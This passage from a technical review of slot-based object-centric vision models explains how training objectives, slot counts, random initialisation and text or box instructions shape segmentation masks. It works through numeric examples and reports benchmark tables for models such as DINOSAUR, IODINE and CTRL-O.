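Two runs of a slot-based model can divide the same image differently, even with no change to the model or its input. A trained IODINE model was run repeatedly on an image of Tetris blocks that has three equally valid divisions. The runs gave different divisions, the same division with the slots in another order, and sometimes an invalid one. Plain K-means can also reach different solutions on identical data from different random starts, as *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) notes. If IODINE took instructions, someone who ran it once under each of two instructions could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the instruction.

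The remedy is to measure the noise first. Run the model many times under each instruction, with a new random start each time. Pair up the masks of any two runs one to one so that their total overlap is as large as possible, since slot order is arbitrary, and measure how well the pairs agree. Let *r*₁₂ be the average agreement between a run under instruction 1 and a run under instruction 2, and let *r*₁₁ and *r*₂₂ be the averages between different runs under the same instruction. The effect of the instruction is then

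$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{11} + r_{22}) - r_{12}$$

For the stack of three chairs next to a table, the division into four objects and the division into stack and table have an ARI of 0.29. If a model ignores its instruction and picks either division at random with equal probability, two runs match perfectly half the time. The average ARI is then 0.64 both between instructions and within an instruction, so Δ is 0, although the average between instructions could look like a considerable effect on its own. If the model instead separates the chairs in 90% of runs when told to count them and in 10% when told to carry them, the average ARI is 0.87 within an instruction and 0.41 between instructions, so Δ is 0.46.

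The ARI can compare whole segmentations without pairing their masks, but it should include the background. In the comparison by Joy and colleagues, a method that had collapsed to a few active slots had the highest foreground-only score (an FG-ARI of 0.50, against 0.19 for Slot Attention). Pairing masks still helps to tell formation from selection. If a mug appears under both instructions and its two masks overlap as well as they do between random starts, its boundary hasn't moved. If they overlap clearly less, the instruction has probably affected formation. When a mask has no partner, the model may simply have left that object out, but a shirt that appears in place of a woman would call for a closer look at the groups inside the model.

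Statisticians have long used the same idea to judge clustering methods. *Clustering Stability* (2010) describes the usual method of clustering slightly different versions of the data and averaging the distances between all pairs of results. *SlotFlow* (2025), which applies slots to mixed signals instead of images, ran a trained model 100 times on one mixture and computed how often two runs assigned the same slot to the same component. This measure is stricter than the grouping test requires, because two slots can swap places without changing any boundaries.

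Using the same random start under both instructions may not isolate the effect of the task, because if an image has two stable divisions, any small change to the input may switch the model from one to the other. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning would show how much of the difference comes from this sensitivity. Learning a fixed start would remove the randomness when the model is used, but it can also change the groups. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) found that random starts gave a higher FG-ARI than learned ones when a model had more slots than it needed. OneFormer has no random start, so its agreement between runs with the same instruction is exactly 1, and the changes that Jain and colleagues measured can't be noise from random starts.

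### Top-down influence without a task

Top-down influences on vision don't always depend on the task, though people often use "top-down" and "task-dependent" as synonyms. Konkle and Alvarez, in a talk for the Vision Sciences Society's *Attention* session (2024), describe top-down feedback that does follow a goal, such as looking for keys, and amplifies key-like features. But in Vecera's experiment with overlapping letters, knowledge of letters sped up people's answers while their task stayed the same. *TDSal* (2026), a paper on predicting where people will look in an image, contrasts an earlier model that used information about object categories but had no explicit goal with models that receive the viewer's task as an input.

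The slot-based model in *Bootstrapping Top-down Information for Self-modulating Slot Attention* (Kim, Kim and Kwak, 2024) is a good test of the distinction. It builds on DINOSAUR but runs Slot Attention twice on each image and uses the first result to guide the second.

The first pass is ordinary Slot Attention, with three rounds of competition. It gives each slot *k* a vector *s*ₖ and an attention map *a*ₖ over the patches. The model then replaces *s*ₖ with the nearest entry *c*ₖ* in a codebook, a list of vectors learned in training. Nobody labels these entries, but many come to stand for recurring things. On COCO, one entry matched pizzas, another zebras and another clocks. The entry serves as a guess at what the slot has found, and the attention map as a guess at where it is. The two guesses combine into a modulation map:

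$$m_k^{c} = \mathrm{MLP}(c_k^*), \qquad m_k^{s} = 1 + (a_k - \bar{a}_k), \qquad M_k = m_k^{s} \otimes m_k^{c}$$

The MLP is a small network that produces one factor per feature channel. *ā*ₖ is the average of the attention map, so the location factors average 1. The symbol ⊗ means that each location factor multiplies each channel factor, so *M*ₖ has one number for every channel of every patch. If three patches have attention weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their location factors are 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. With channel factors of 2 and 0.5, a value vector (1, 1) becomes (2.8, 0.7) at the first patch and (1.2, 0.3) at the third.

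The second pass uses the same weights and initial slots, but each slot now draws on its own rescaled copy of the value vectors. The keys don't change, so the first round produces exactly the same attention map in both passes. The groups can only begin to differ in the second round, after the different values have updated the slots. This counts as formation because, in the examples that Kim and colleagues show, the second pass sharpens the edges of maps that were roughly right and rearranges maps that had failed to separate objects.

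The scores mostly went up. Against the team's own reproduction of DINOSAUR, FG-ARI rose from 53.8 to 59.7 on MOVi-E and from 34.1 to 37.4 on COCO, and mBO rose from 34.5 to 39.3 and from 31.4 to 33.0. On PASCAL VOC mBO rose from 41.2 to 43.9 but FG-ARI slipped from 27.0 to 26.7, well within the spread between runs. Kim and colleagues suggest that FG-ARI had little to register there because many of the photographs show a single object. They also removed or changed parts of the model in shorter training runs on COCO:

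| Version | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR, three rounds | 34.8 | 30.5 |
| DINOSAUR, six rounds | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Second pass, location factors only | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| Second pass, channel factors only | 36.0 | 31.9 |
| Both factors, slots used directly without a codebook | 36.3 | 32.3 |
| Both factors, 256 codebook entries | 32.6 | 30.5 |
| Both factors, 512 codebook entries | 37.3 | 32.7 |
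| Both factors, 1,024 codebook entries | 31.4 | 29.8 |

There is decent evidence that feedback helps, but weaker evidence that learned concepts are the reason. Six rounds without feedback did worse than three, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. The location factors alone account for most of the rise in mBO. With 512 entries, the codebook adds a point of FG-ARI over using the slots directly, but with 256 or 1,024 the model falls below unmodified DINOSAUR. The codebook size can be chosen without annotations, by doubling it until the model stops using the entries more evenly.

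Kim and colleagues describe top-down information as "task-driven contextual cues" and give the example of finding vehicles in a busy street, where it would favour features such as wheels and windows. But a user can't tell this model to look for vehicles. The codebook entry depends on the first-pass slot, which depends on the image, the weights and the random start, so the whole procedure is still *F*(*x*; *θ*, *K*, *ε*), with no *i*. Given the same random start, someone who wants to count the chairs in an image and someone who wants to carry them get identical masks. The codebook does depend on the training data, so a model trained on streets might well group a kitchen differently, but that is dependence on training rather than on the task, and plain DINOSAUR could have it too.

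Other slot-based models also add higher-level information. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) applies the location factors to radar images. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first trains a component to tell foreground from background without labels, then feeds its output into Slot Attention. The designers decided that the foreground matters, and the user cannot change that. Unlike slot-based models such as CTRL-O and STORM, none of these models takes an instruction as input.

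### A task without top-down influence

Mask2Former, the model that Jain and colleagues set out to improve on, computes its image features in a single pass and doesn't revise them using later results. It also takes no instructions. For the best results, engineers train it separately for each of three tasks, with 160,000 training steps per task on ADE20K, and end up with three sets of weights.

The version trained on semantic masks learns to give both mugs one mask, because its training examples had one mask per category. The version trained on instance masks has the same architecture, but it learns to give each mug in the same photograph its own mask. Once trained, each model produces the same masks whatever they are used for, so observing only one model would not reveal that the task affected its segmentation when someone chose the training masks.

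| What the masks depend on | Example | What it means for someone reading a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective or data | Mask2Former trained for categories or for single objects | The mask is weak evidence about the same architecture after different training |
| Instruction, by selection | Shatter and Gather given a new phrase | A missing object may still have a slot, and the old boundaries still hold |
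| Instruction, by formation | UnSAMv2 given another value of *g*, unless its features already hold the hierarchy | The boundary may hold only for the instruction that produced it |
| Readout | K-means or another clustering rule on the same DINO features | The mask reflects the clustering rule as well as the model |
| Top-down feedback, no instruction | Self-modulating Slot Attention | The viewer's purpose has no effect, though the training data may |
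| Random start | IODINE on the ambiguous Tetris blocks | One mask is one draw, and another run may differ |

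## How the training objective shapes the groups in Slot Attention

The code of Slot Attention contains no definition of an object. In the supplement to their paper, Locatello and colleagues write that segmentation is "solely driven by the downstream task" and that the algorithm doesn't distinguish between clustering objects, colours or regions of space. If they are right, the masks should depend strongly on training, and we should be able to find the steps of the algorithm where the objective affects them.

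### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm takes *N* feature vectors from an encoder, one for each patch, and rescales each to a standard mean and spread. It then draws *K* slots at random from a normal distribution whose mean and width it has learned. Because all slots come from the same distribution, no slot is reserved for mugs or for the left side of the image, and a user can draw more slots than the model had in training.

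Three identical rounds follow. In each one, learned matrices turn every patch *n* into a key *k*ₙ and a value *v*ₙ, and every slot *j* into a query *q*ⱼ. The algorithm compares each patch with each slot and computes

$$A_{nj} = \frac{\exp(q_j^\top k_n/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp(q_l^\top k_n/\sqrt{D})}$$

where *D* is the length of the keys and queries. The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, which is what makes them compete. Ordinary attention divides by a sum over patches instead, which would let two slots both take the mug while neither took the table. When Locatello and colleagues tried that version, results got much worse on both of their tasks.

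Each slot then receives an average of the values, weighted by its share of each patch:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_{n} A_{nj}\, v_n}{\sum_{n} A_{nj}}$$

Dividing by the slot's total weight keeps the update for a slot on a small mug on the same scale as that for a slot on the whole table. A small recurrent network, which has learned how much of the old slot to keep, combines *u*ⱼ with the slot from the previous round. Another small network adds a correction, and the result enters the next round. On CLEVR, the maps from round one still put parts of several objects into one slot, but by round two the slots have specialised.

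To lower the loss, training adjusts the matrices, the two small networks, the starting distribution and usually the encoder. Patches join the same group when their keys match the same query, so the groups depend on which information training has kept in the keys.

### Same image, different objects

Suppose an image has four patches, each red or blue and on the left or the right. Color is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and position is +1 for left and −1 for right. Two slots start at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

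Suppose training has produced keys that keep only the colour and double it, and queries that keep only the slot's colour coordinate. Keys and queries are then single numbers, so *D* = 1. A red patch scores 2 with slot one and −2 with slot two, and its weight on slot one is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{-2}} = 0.982$$

If the keys and queries keep position instead, the same calculation sends the left patches to slot one.

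| Patch | Code | Weight on slot one if the keys keep colour | Weight on slot one if the keys keep position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, left | (1, 1) | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Red, right | (1, −1) | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Blue, left | (−1, 1) | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Blue, right | (−1, −1) | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The image and the starting slots are the same in both cases, but the image is divided into different objects. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two divisions is −0.5, which means they agree less than expected by chance.

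The keys that the model learns depend on the training loss. For simplicity, suppose each value is the patch's own code and each slot becomes the weighted average of the values. With colour keys, slot one moves to (0.964, 0), so it stores "red" but not position. A decoder that has to recover each patch's colour from its slot is then off by 0.036, a squared error of about 0.001. With position keys, slot one moves to (0, 0.964). Red and blue cancel in the average, so the squared error for colour is 1 at every patch. Training to recover colour therefore favours colour keys, and training to recover position favours position keys.

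If the keys kept colour and position equally, the red patch on the right and the blue patch on the left would be tied between the two slots, and the slots' random starting values would determine the grouping. For example, if the slots began at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), the patches would be grouped by colour, and the next rounds would strengthen that division.

Different objectives can also produce the same groups on some images. If both red patches were on the left and both blue ones on the right, colour keys and position keys would give the same groups. Many test images are similar. A CLEVR sphere, for example, has one colour, one material and one location, so objectives that emphasise quite different properties can still lead to the same boundary around it.

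### Reconstruction and property prediction

Locatello and colleagues trained Slot Attention on two tasks, neither of which used masks. The first was to reconstruct the image from the slots. The second was to predict each object's position, shape, material, colour and size by applying a small classifier to each slot separately. Because slots have no fixed order, a matching algorithm pairs the predictions with the labelled objects before the loss compares them.

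The decoder masks of the reconstruction model reached an FG-ARI of 98.8 out of 100 on CLEVR6. The attention maps of the property model reached an ARI of 78.0 on CLEVR10, the full dataset with up to ten objects per scene. The gap can't be attributed to the task, because the two figures come from different images and different kinds of mask, and the researchers shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels to score the attention maps. The property model also had ten slots instead of seven and a coarser encoder.

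The two tasks also favour similar groups, because the property labels come one per object and evenly coloured solids are easy to reconstruct when each slot holds one of them. Locatello and colleagues found a better hint of a difference when they removed the position information from the features. The property model predicted colours, shapes and other categories as well as before, but the reconstruction model's ARI dropped significantly. The two objectives seem to rely on position to different degrees, though the property result measures prediction accuracy and the reconstruction result measures the masks.

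When the training objective doesn't favor one grouping over another, the grouping a model learns depends on chance. Most runs on CLEVR spread the plain background over all the slots, which does not hurt the reconstruction. But when the researchers trained five models with eleven slots, one put the background in its own slot. FG-ARI excludes the background, so it doesn't measure this difference.

One of five models trained on Tetrominoes, a dataset of simple block shapes, cut the images into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues excluded it from their average. Its reconstruction error was much higher than that of the others, so the objective favoured the blocks and training had got stuck in a poor solution. A strange mask from one training run is therefore weak evidence about what the objective favours.

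Without its learned projections and update networks, Slot Attention becomes a form of soft K-means clustering, and its score on CLEVR6 falls from 98.8 to 75.5. The same parts made little difference in the comparison by Joy and colleagues, probably because DINO's training had already done most of the grouping.

### What the slots have to rebuild

Photographs test the objective better than CLEVR does, because their colour and object boundaries agree much less often. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* first trained slots to rebuild the pixels of COCO photographs, using a pretrained DINO encoder that was frozen in one version and trainable in another. Both versions produced striped masks. DINOSAUR, which has to rebuild DINO's features instead, produced masks that follow objects. The photographs, pretrained weights and number of slots were the same, but the decoder was different,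 so this is close to a direct test of whether the groups depend on training, though not a perfectly clean one.

Their explanation is that a model can reduce its pixel error quickly by capturing low-level statistics such as colour, without finding any objects. DINO's features vary relatively little within an object, so a slot can encode a whole object easily. This seems plausible, and the same pattern appears on rendered scenes. On MOVi-E, cutting every image into the same 24 blocks gives an FG-ARI of 45.4 and an mBO of 24.3. Slot Attention trained on pixels did no better, scoring 45.0 and 24.0, while DINOSAUR scored 65.1 and 35.5.

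This is good evidence that the objective determines whether slots represent objects at all, but weaker evidence that it determines which objects they represent, since the stripes wouldn't be useful for any purpose.

To see how much the choice of features matters, Seitzer and colleagues replaced DINO with three other methods that learn from images without labels. MoCo-v3 and MSN resemble DINO in that they train a network to give similar features to altered views of an image. MAE trains a network to fill in hidden patches. The researchers also compared two decoders. One is a small network (an MLP) that works on each slot and each patch separately and mixes the results using decoder masks. The other is a transformer that rebuilds the patches one after another, with access to all the slots and all earlier patches. These are their scores on COCO with a frozen encoder and seven slots:

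| Features | FG-ARI, MLP | mBO per object, MLP | mBO per category, MLP | FG-ARI, transformer | mBO per object, transformer | mBO per category, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 40.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 34.1 | 31.6 | 39.7 |
| MoCo-v3 | 39.8 | 27.4 | 30.4 | 35.2 | 31.4 | 38.5 |
| MSN | 39.0 | 28.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 | 31.1 | 37.2 |
| MAE | 42.3 | 29.1 | 32.2 | 32.8 | 30.2 | 33.2 |

For DINO, MoCo-v3 and MSN, the choice of decoder matters more than the choice of features. Replacing the MLP decoder with a transformer raises the category score by 6 to 9 points and lowers FG-ARI by 4 to 6. In the photograph of the woman at the table, a model with the transformer decoder is more likely to put both mugs into one slot. MAE features, however, give the best FG-ARI with the MLP and the worst with the transformer, so the effect of the target features can depend on the decoder.

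Seitzer and colleagues suggest that the transformer merges related objects because it takes in the whole image and is more expressive. Presumably it can use the patches it has already rebuilt to determine where each mug goes, so one slot that stores "mug" is enough. The MLP receives only the slot and a position, so a shared slot would have to store the locations of both mugs. The two decoders also supply different kinds of mask, but this probably explains little of the gap. In the transformer version, switching from the decoder's attention to the slots' own attention maps lowered the share of images with a correctly located object only from 67.2% to 66.0%.

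The MLP version can separate objects that look exactly alike, which a model that grouped by category would merge. When Seitzer and colleagues rendered MOVi-C scenes in which one object appears several times, FG-ARI fell only from 68.6 on ordinary scenes to 68.1.

A decoder can also be too powerful for the slots to separate an image into groups. With a larger encoder and 784 patches per image, the transformer version put whole images into one or two slots, and its FG-ARI fell to 13.1. Reducing the target to 196 patches brought it back up to 35.8. Both versions used the same squared-error loss, which produces groups only if the decoder needs information from several slots to make the error small. The grouping therefore depends on both the objective and the decoder.

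### Retraining the encoder

When the encoder is frozen, the training objective can change how the slots group features but not the features themselves. Seitzer and colleagues found that DINOSAUR's slots stopped focusing on objects when they trained the encoder too. Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning*, attribute this to the encoder's features also serving as the training target. They therefore trained the encoder but used a frozen copy of it to provide the target.

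On COCO, this raised FG-ARI from 42.5 to 46.5, and better training settings raised it further to 48.5. The mBO rose from 28.8 to 30.7. Before the extra training, the encoder's features mostly grouped by category, so all the human heads in a photograph had similar features. Afterwards, the features separated people from one another and grouped the parts of each person together. Plain K-means on the features gave an FG-ARI of 27.4 before the extra training and 34.0 after. The clustering method was the same both times, so the new objective must have changed the features themselves.

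The encoder also doesn't need to start from pretrained weights. With a randomly initialised transformer, the model reached an FG-ARI of 42.3, about the same as with frozen DINOv2 features, but it was still learning to predict DINOv2's features. Most of the information about what belongs together can apparently come from this target, which was shaped by DINOv2's pretraining objective.

Geusen and Konukoglu (2026) report in *Mask-Supervised Object-Centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* that methods that learn both the division and the features from scratch on natural images produce regions that don't match objects in crowded scenes. The methods that do find objects depend on encoders pretrained on millions of images. For photographs, then, "the downstream task" in Locatello and colleagues' statement has to include the encoder's pretraining task.

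The training data seem to matter less, provided they are varied photographs. Didolkar and colleagues found that DINOSAUR did poorly on photographs when trained on rendered scenes, but did well on both when trained on photographs. Their retrained version, which used only COCO, scored about as well on most other datasets as versions trained on those datasets. This is some evidence that a good objective leads to comparable groupings across many kinds of image, though similar scores don't guarantee similar masks.

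### The number of slots

Changing the number of slots can affect the masks as much as changing the target, even though the number of slots is not part of the loss. On MOVi-E, Seitzer and colleagues trained DINOSAUR with 24 slots, enough for the scenes with the most objects, and got an FG-ARI of 65.1. With 11 slots, FG-ARI rose to 79.3, but mBO fell from 35.5 to 32.7. Most scenes have fewer objects than the maximum, so the extra slots had been splitting objects.

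On PASCAL VOC photographs, increasing the number of slots in DINOSAUR from four to six raised mBO from 34.2 to 44.0 and lowered FG-ARI from 29.6 to 24.8. On COCO, seven slots matched the category masks best, and 9 to 11 matched the object masks best. DINOSAUR tends to group related things together when it has few slots and to divide objects into parts when it has many. An engineer who wants a mask for each mug could therefore use the same training images and loss as one who wants a single mask for "crockery", but choose a different number of slots.

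Adding slots after training doesn't simply undo this. Seitzer and colleagues found that a model trained with 11 slots on MOVi-E and then given 24 did considerably better than one trained with 24. They conclude that the model learns to focus on objects of a certain scale because of the number of slots used in training.

Several newer methods try to vary the number of groups from image to image. In *MetaSlot*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute poor segmentations to both the fixed number of slots and their random starting values. Their model runs Slot Attention once and matches each slot to the nearest of 512 learned prototypes. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps one and discards the rest. The remaining prototypes become the starting slots for another run. This removes duplicates when two slots cover the same train. But the rule can't distinguish a second slot on the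 same mug from a slot on a second mug if both match the same prototype, so it could also push the model towards grouping by category.

Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, merge slots by where they attend instead. For two slots with attention weights *a*ₙ and *b*ₙ on patch *n*, they multiply the two weights at every patch, add up the products to get *S*, and measure the overlap as

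$$\text{overlap} = \frac{S}{\sum_n a_n + \sum_n b_n - S}, \qquad S = \sum_n a_n b_n$$

The model merges the pair of slots with the largest overlap, recomputes the overlaps, and repeats until none exceeds a threshold. If two slots each have weight 0.5 on all four patches of a mug, their overlap is 1/3, the highest value possible before any merging because the weights on a patch can't add up to more than one. If one slot has all the weight on the handle and the other has all the weight on the body, their overlap is 0 and they never merge, so an object split cleanly into parts stays split.

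On PASCAL VOC, DINOSAUR's mBO per object was 44.0. Merging slots in a trained model raised it to 46.0, and merging during training raised it to 47.8. Merging after training is only selection by the earlier definitions, because it joins whole groups without moving their edges. The further gain from merging during training suggests that it also changes formation. When Chatzisavvas and colleagues stopped the merging step from influencing the slots through training, the score was only 45.8.

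Merging also raised FG-ARI on MOVi-E from 32.24 to 64.11. Chatzisavvas and colleagues mention this as a reason to distrust the score, which they say favours models that divide scenes too little. Researchers who choose their settings by FG-ARI may therefore build a preference for coarse grouping into the model, just as a training objective can.

Even with the number of slots fixed, the groups depend on which encoder layer is used. DINOSAUR takes its features from the last of DINO's 12 layers. In *MUFASA*, Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions on individual layers, using each layer as both input and target. In a photograph of a person with a dog, the slots on layer 10 grouped the two together. Slots on later layers separated them but included some of the background. Bock and colleagues then matched and fused slots from several layers, which gave better masks than any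 single layer. The photograph and the pretrained network were the same throughout, so DINO's features don't determine a single division of the scene into objects, even before a task is introduced.

### Training for tasks that conflict

A decisive test would train one slot model on the same images for two tasks that require different groups. The comparisons so far only come close. Locatello and colleagues changed the task, but both tasks required one slot per object. When Seitzer and colleagues changed the training target on the same photographs, pixel reconstruction produced stripes rather than a useful alternative grouping.

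Geusen and Konukoglu describe two tasks that conflict. A model should give two horses similar features to classify animals, but it has to tell them apart to track them in a race. Their experiments come fairly close to the desired comparison, although they use a vision transformer without slots, trained on COCO with masks provided. They trained the same architecture for the same number of epochs with different losses, then clustered its features with K-means on ADE20K. A loss that only made each object's features agree across altered views gave an FG-ARI of 0.312. Adding a loss that pushes apart the patches of different objects in the same image raised it to 0.409.

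So adding a loss that explicitly rewards separating instances changed the groups that a fixed readout could recover. Geusen and Konukoglu ran each configuration only once, and the extra loss supplements the other loss rather than opposing it. The masks also defined what counted as an instance, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary task would produce the same shift by itself.

Researchers could easily build a sharper test with CLEVR by keeping the images, encoder and number of slots, and changing only the labels for property prediction. One version would have a target for each object, and the other would have a target for each colour, giving the number of objects of that colour. In a scene with two red and two blue objects of equal size, the foreground ARI between the two models' attention maps should be about 0.5 if training on colours makes the model merge objects of the same colour,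 and close to 1 if the image determines the groups. Several training runs with identical labels would show how much disagreement to expect by chance.

Unchanged masks would be convincing only if the encoder were fairly weak. A powerful encoder could put the count of red objects into the features of every red patch before Slot Attention begins, and a slot covering a single red cube could then give the right answer.

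### Can theory fix the objects?

Someone could reply that all this variation comes from imperfect methods, and that a well-designed model would recover the true objects whatever its makers wanted them for. Identifiability theory makes this precise. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023) assumes that a hidden set of true slots *z*₁, …, *z*_K generated each image, and gives conditions under which every inferred slot captures exactly one of them:

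$$\hat z_j = h_j\!\left(z_{\pi(j)}\right)$$

Here *π* is a reordering of the slots and *h*ⱼ is an invertible function. The inferred slot may encode the mug in a different format, but it contains everything about the mug and nothing about the plate.

The proof assumes that each pixel depends on only one object and that the parts of an object share information. It also requires the model to lose no information and to rebuild each pixel from only one slot. Then mixing parts of different objects takes more space than storing whole ones. Suppose a mug needs three numbers, for its colour, the shape of its handle and the shape of its body, and a plate needs three for its colour, rim and centre. The handle alone needs two numbers, and so does the body, because both need the colour. Two slots with room for three numbers each can hold the mug and the plate, but a slot with the handle and the rim would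 need room for four.

For rendered scenes in which objects vary independently, the theory gives one correct division and a reason to expect the best reconstruction models to agree with it. This counts against the claim that only the task can define an object. The theory also fits Greff and colleagues' idea that objects should follow the borders of predictability.

However, the true slots depend on an assumption about how the images arose, and for photographs someone has to supply that assumption. Under that assumption, what counts as an object also depends on the dataset. If every mug in a collection has the same colour as the plate beside it, describing the pair takes five numbers instead of six, and by the same argument the mug and plate should share a slot. Adding photographs of mismatched mugs and plates would make them two objects. Overlap is another difficulty, because the position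 of a mug in front of a plate affects which of the plate's pixels are visible.

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* also points out that none of the object-centric methods it considers explicitly optimises for the theorem's condition that each pixel depend on a single slot. It presents some experimental evidence that slots in existing models contain information about other objects, which the decoder doesn't use when it rebuilds the image. The masks can then look right even though the slots violate the theorem's conditions, so a slot's mask may not show everything the slot contains.

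The requirement that the model lose no information restricts the result even more. Only a model that can rebuild the whole image meets it, which in effect makes reconstruction the task. A model trained to count the objects of each colour can discard their shapes and positions, so the theorem doesn't imply that two red cubes will get separate slots.

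## Slots conditioned on an instruction

When the keys support more than one division of an image, the slots' random starting values can determine which division Slot Attention produces. An engineer can replace some of these values with an instruction, such as a point in the image or a phrase.

In the earlier example with four patches, the keys kept colour and position equally, and slots that started at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) grouped the patches by colour. If the slots start at (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1) instead, slot one has a weight of only 0.33 on the red patch on the right in the first round, and this patch joins the blue one on the right. But if training has left only colour in the keys, both starts group the patches by colour, so an instruction can only produce divisions that training has left possible.

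### Boxes and points

*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAVi, a version of Slot Attention for video that accepts hints about objects in the first frame. A hint can be a mask, a bounding box or the point at the centre of the box, and a small network turns it into the starting value of a slot. In later frames, each slot starts from a prediction based on its previous value, which helps it stay on the same object. SAVi is trained to predict optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel, and its loss does not use masks.

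Rough hints are enough for SAVi to segment objects. On rendered videos of scanned objects in front of photographic backgrounds, its FG-ARI was 78.3 with points as hints, 77.4 with boxes and 70.4 with full masks. The points could be off by about 20% of an object's size before the predicted masks got worse. Without hints, the scores dropped considerably.

One of these videos shows a pair of green fists, which the dataset treats as a single object. When Kipf and colleagues gave the trained model one box around both fists, one slot attended to both, but when they gave it a box for each fist, each got its own slot. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it supports their view that what counts as an object depends on the task. They also argue that dividing a scene on demand is more flexible than representing a hierarchy of parts all at once.

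*SAVi++* (2022) extended the approach to real-world videos, again with boxes in the first frame as an optional hint. A box already gives the object's location and much of its extent, which the model would have to find for itself if it were given a phrase.

### From a phrase to a slot

*CTRL-O* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2025) extends DINOSAUR to accept phrases along with an image. The model, also called CTRL-O, accepts up to one phrase per slot. For the photograph of the woman at the table, a user could ask for "the mug on the left" and "the plate". Two slots should then represent those objects, and the remaining slots should cover everything else.

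A language model turns each phrase into a vector, and a learned projection resizes that vector to the length of a slot. CTRL-O adds the result to the starting value of one slot, though in the paper's pseudocode the result replaces the starting value. Slots without a phrase start at random. The slots then compete over the usual rounds for features from a frozen DINOv2 encoder and three trainable transformer layers. The phrase doesn't change these features, so it can affect the grouping only through the slots.

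The decoder also receives the phrase. After the last round, the model joins each slot to its phrase and passes the pair through a small network. The decoder then rebuilds the DINOv2 features from the network's output.

The last addition is a contrastive loss, which rewards a slot for attending to patches that match its phrase. For slot *i*, the model averages the patch features *h*ₙ using the slot's attention weights *a*ᵢₙ, and another small network turns this average into a vector *z*ᵢ that it can compare with phrases:

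$$z_i = \mathrm{MLP}\Big(\sum_n a_{in} h_n\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot l_i/\tau)}{\sum_{t}\exp(z_i \cdot l_t/\tau)}$$

Here *l*ᵢ is the slot's own phrase, the sum over *t* covers all phrases in the current batch of training images, and *τ* is 0.1. Suppose the batch has only two phrases, "mug" and "plate". If the mug slot attends to the mug, its vector might score 0.5 with "mug" and 0.3 with "plate", which gives a loss of 0.13. If it attends to the plate and the scores are reversed, the loss is 2.13, and training shifts the slot's attention towards the mug.

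The loss uses the patch features under the slot's attention map rather than the slot. The slot already contains the phrase, so a loss on it could be low even if the slot did not attend to the mug.

### How often the slot finds its object

To test whether slots follow their phrases, Didolkar and colleagues use a score called Binding Hits. A slot scores a hit if its decoder mask and the true mask of the named object overlap more than any other pairing of predicted and true masks. The researchers trained several versions on COCO:

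| Version | Binding Hits (%) | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase in the starting value only | 8.1 | 34.5 | 22.4 |
| Plus phrase in the decoder | 10.1 | 43.8 | 25.8 |
| Plus contrastive loss | 56.3 | 44.8 | 27.3 |
| Plus both | 61.3 | 47.5 | 27.2 |
| Phrase in the starting value, trained on true masks | 71.2 | 69.8 | 35.4 |

Putting an instruction into a slot has little effect unless training rewards the model for using it. With seven slots, a random pick would find the one that best fits the mug 14% of the time, so 8.1% is no evidence that the phrases had any influence. The reconstruction loss doesn't require the slot that started from "mug" to represent the mug, as long as some slot does.

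Better segmentation also doesn't mean that the slots follow instructions. Giving the phrase to the decoder raised FG-ARI by 9 points but Binding Hits by only 2. Nearly all the improvement in finding the named object came from the contrastive loss, so comparing only FG-ARI scores would overstate how much the decoder change helped.

The decoder step also complicates the scoring, because Binding Hits uses decoder masks, and a decoder that receives the phrase could change its mask even if the slot's attention map stayed the same. Such a change can't explain most of the result, since the version with only the contrastive loss already reaches 56.3%.

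More importantly, the instruction in this test includes the object's location. COCO photographs often show several objects of one category, and the word "mug" can't distinguish between two mugs. Didolkar and colleagues therefore combined the category name with the coordinates of the object's centre and used both in the contrastive loss. The 61.3% doesn't measure how well slots follow language, because a model could ignore the word and still find many objects from their coordinates.

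The simplest version's poor result is a little surprising, because SAVi's slots followed points without a contrastive loss. Perhaps SAVi depended more on its hints. On the harder videos, its slots settled on fixed regions of the image when it had neither hints nor optical flow, so using the hints lowered its loss. DINOv2 features are easy to group even when the slots start at random, so a hint helps less. The two models differ in too many other ways to be sure of this explanation.

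### Language without coordinates

Removing the coordinates from CTRL-O made training collapse, because the model could satisfy the contrastive loss with information from the phrase used to initialize the slot. Didolkar and colleagues solved this by taking the loss's image features and phrase vectors from CLIP, while a different language model still supplied the slot's initial values. The slot's attention weights then had to select CLIP features that matched the phrase.

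They trained this version on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with descriptions of regions, and tested it on referring expressions, phrases that pick out one object in a photograph. The natural comparison is Shatter and Gather, the model by Kim and colleagues that forms its slots from the image alone and uses the phrase only to select among them. *CTRL-O* (2025) lists the mean IoU of both models, as percentages, on seven test sets:

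| Test set | Shatter and Gather | CTRL-O, language only | CTRL-O, language and centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, validation | 21.8 | 21.8 | 28.2 |
| RefCOCO, test A | 19.0 | 20.1 | 33.1 |
| RefCOCO, test B | 25.0 | 21.6 | 27.1 |
| RefCOCO+, validation | 22.2 | 21.9 | 25.9 |
| RefCOCO+, test A | 19.9 | 21.5 | 30.6 |
| RefCOCO+, test B | 24.9 | 21.4 | 22.6 |
| Gref, validation | 25.9 | 25.3 | 30.5 |

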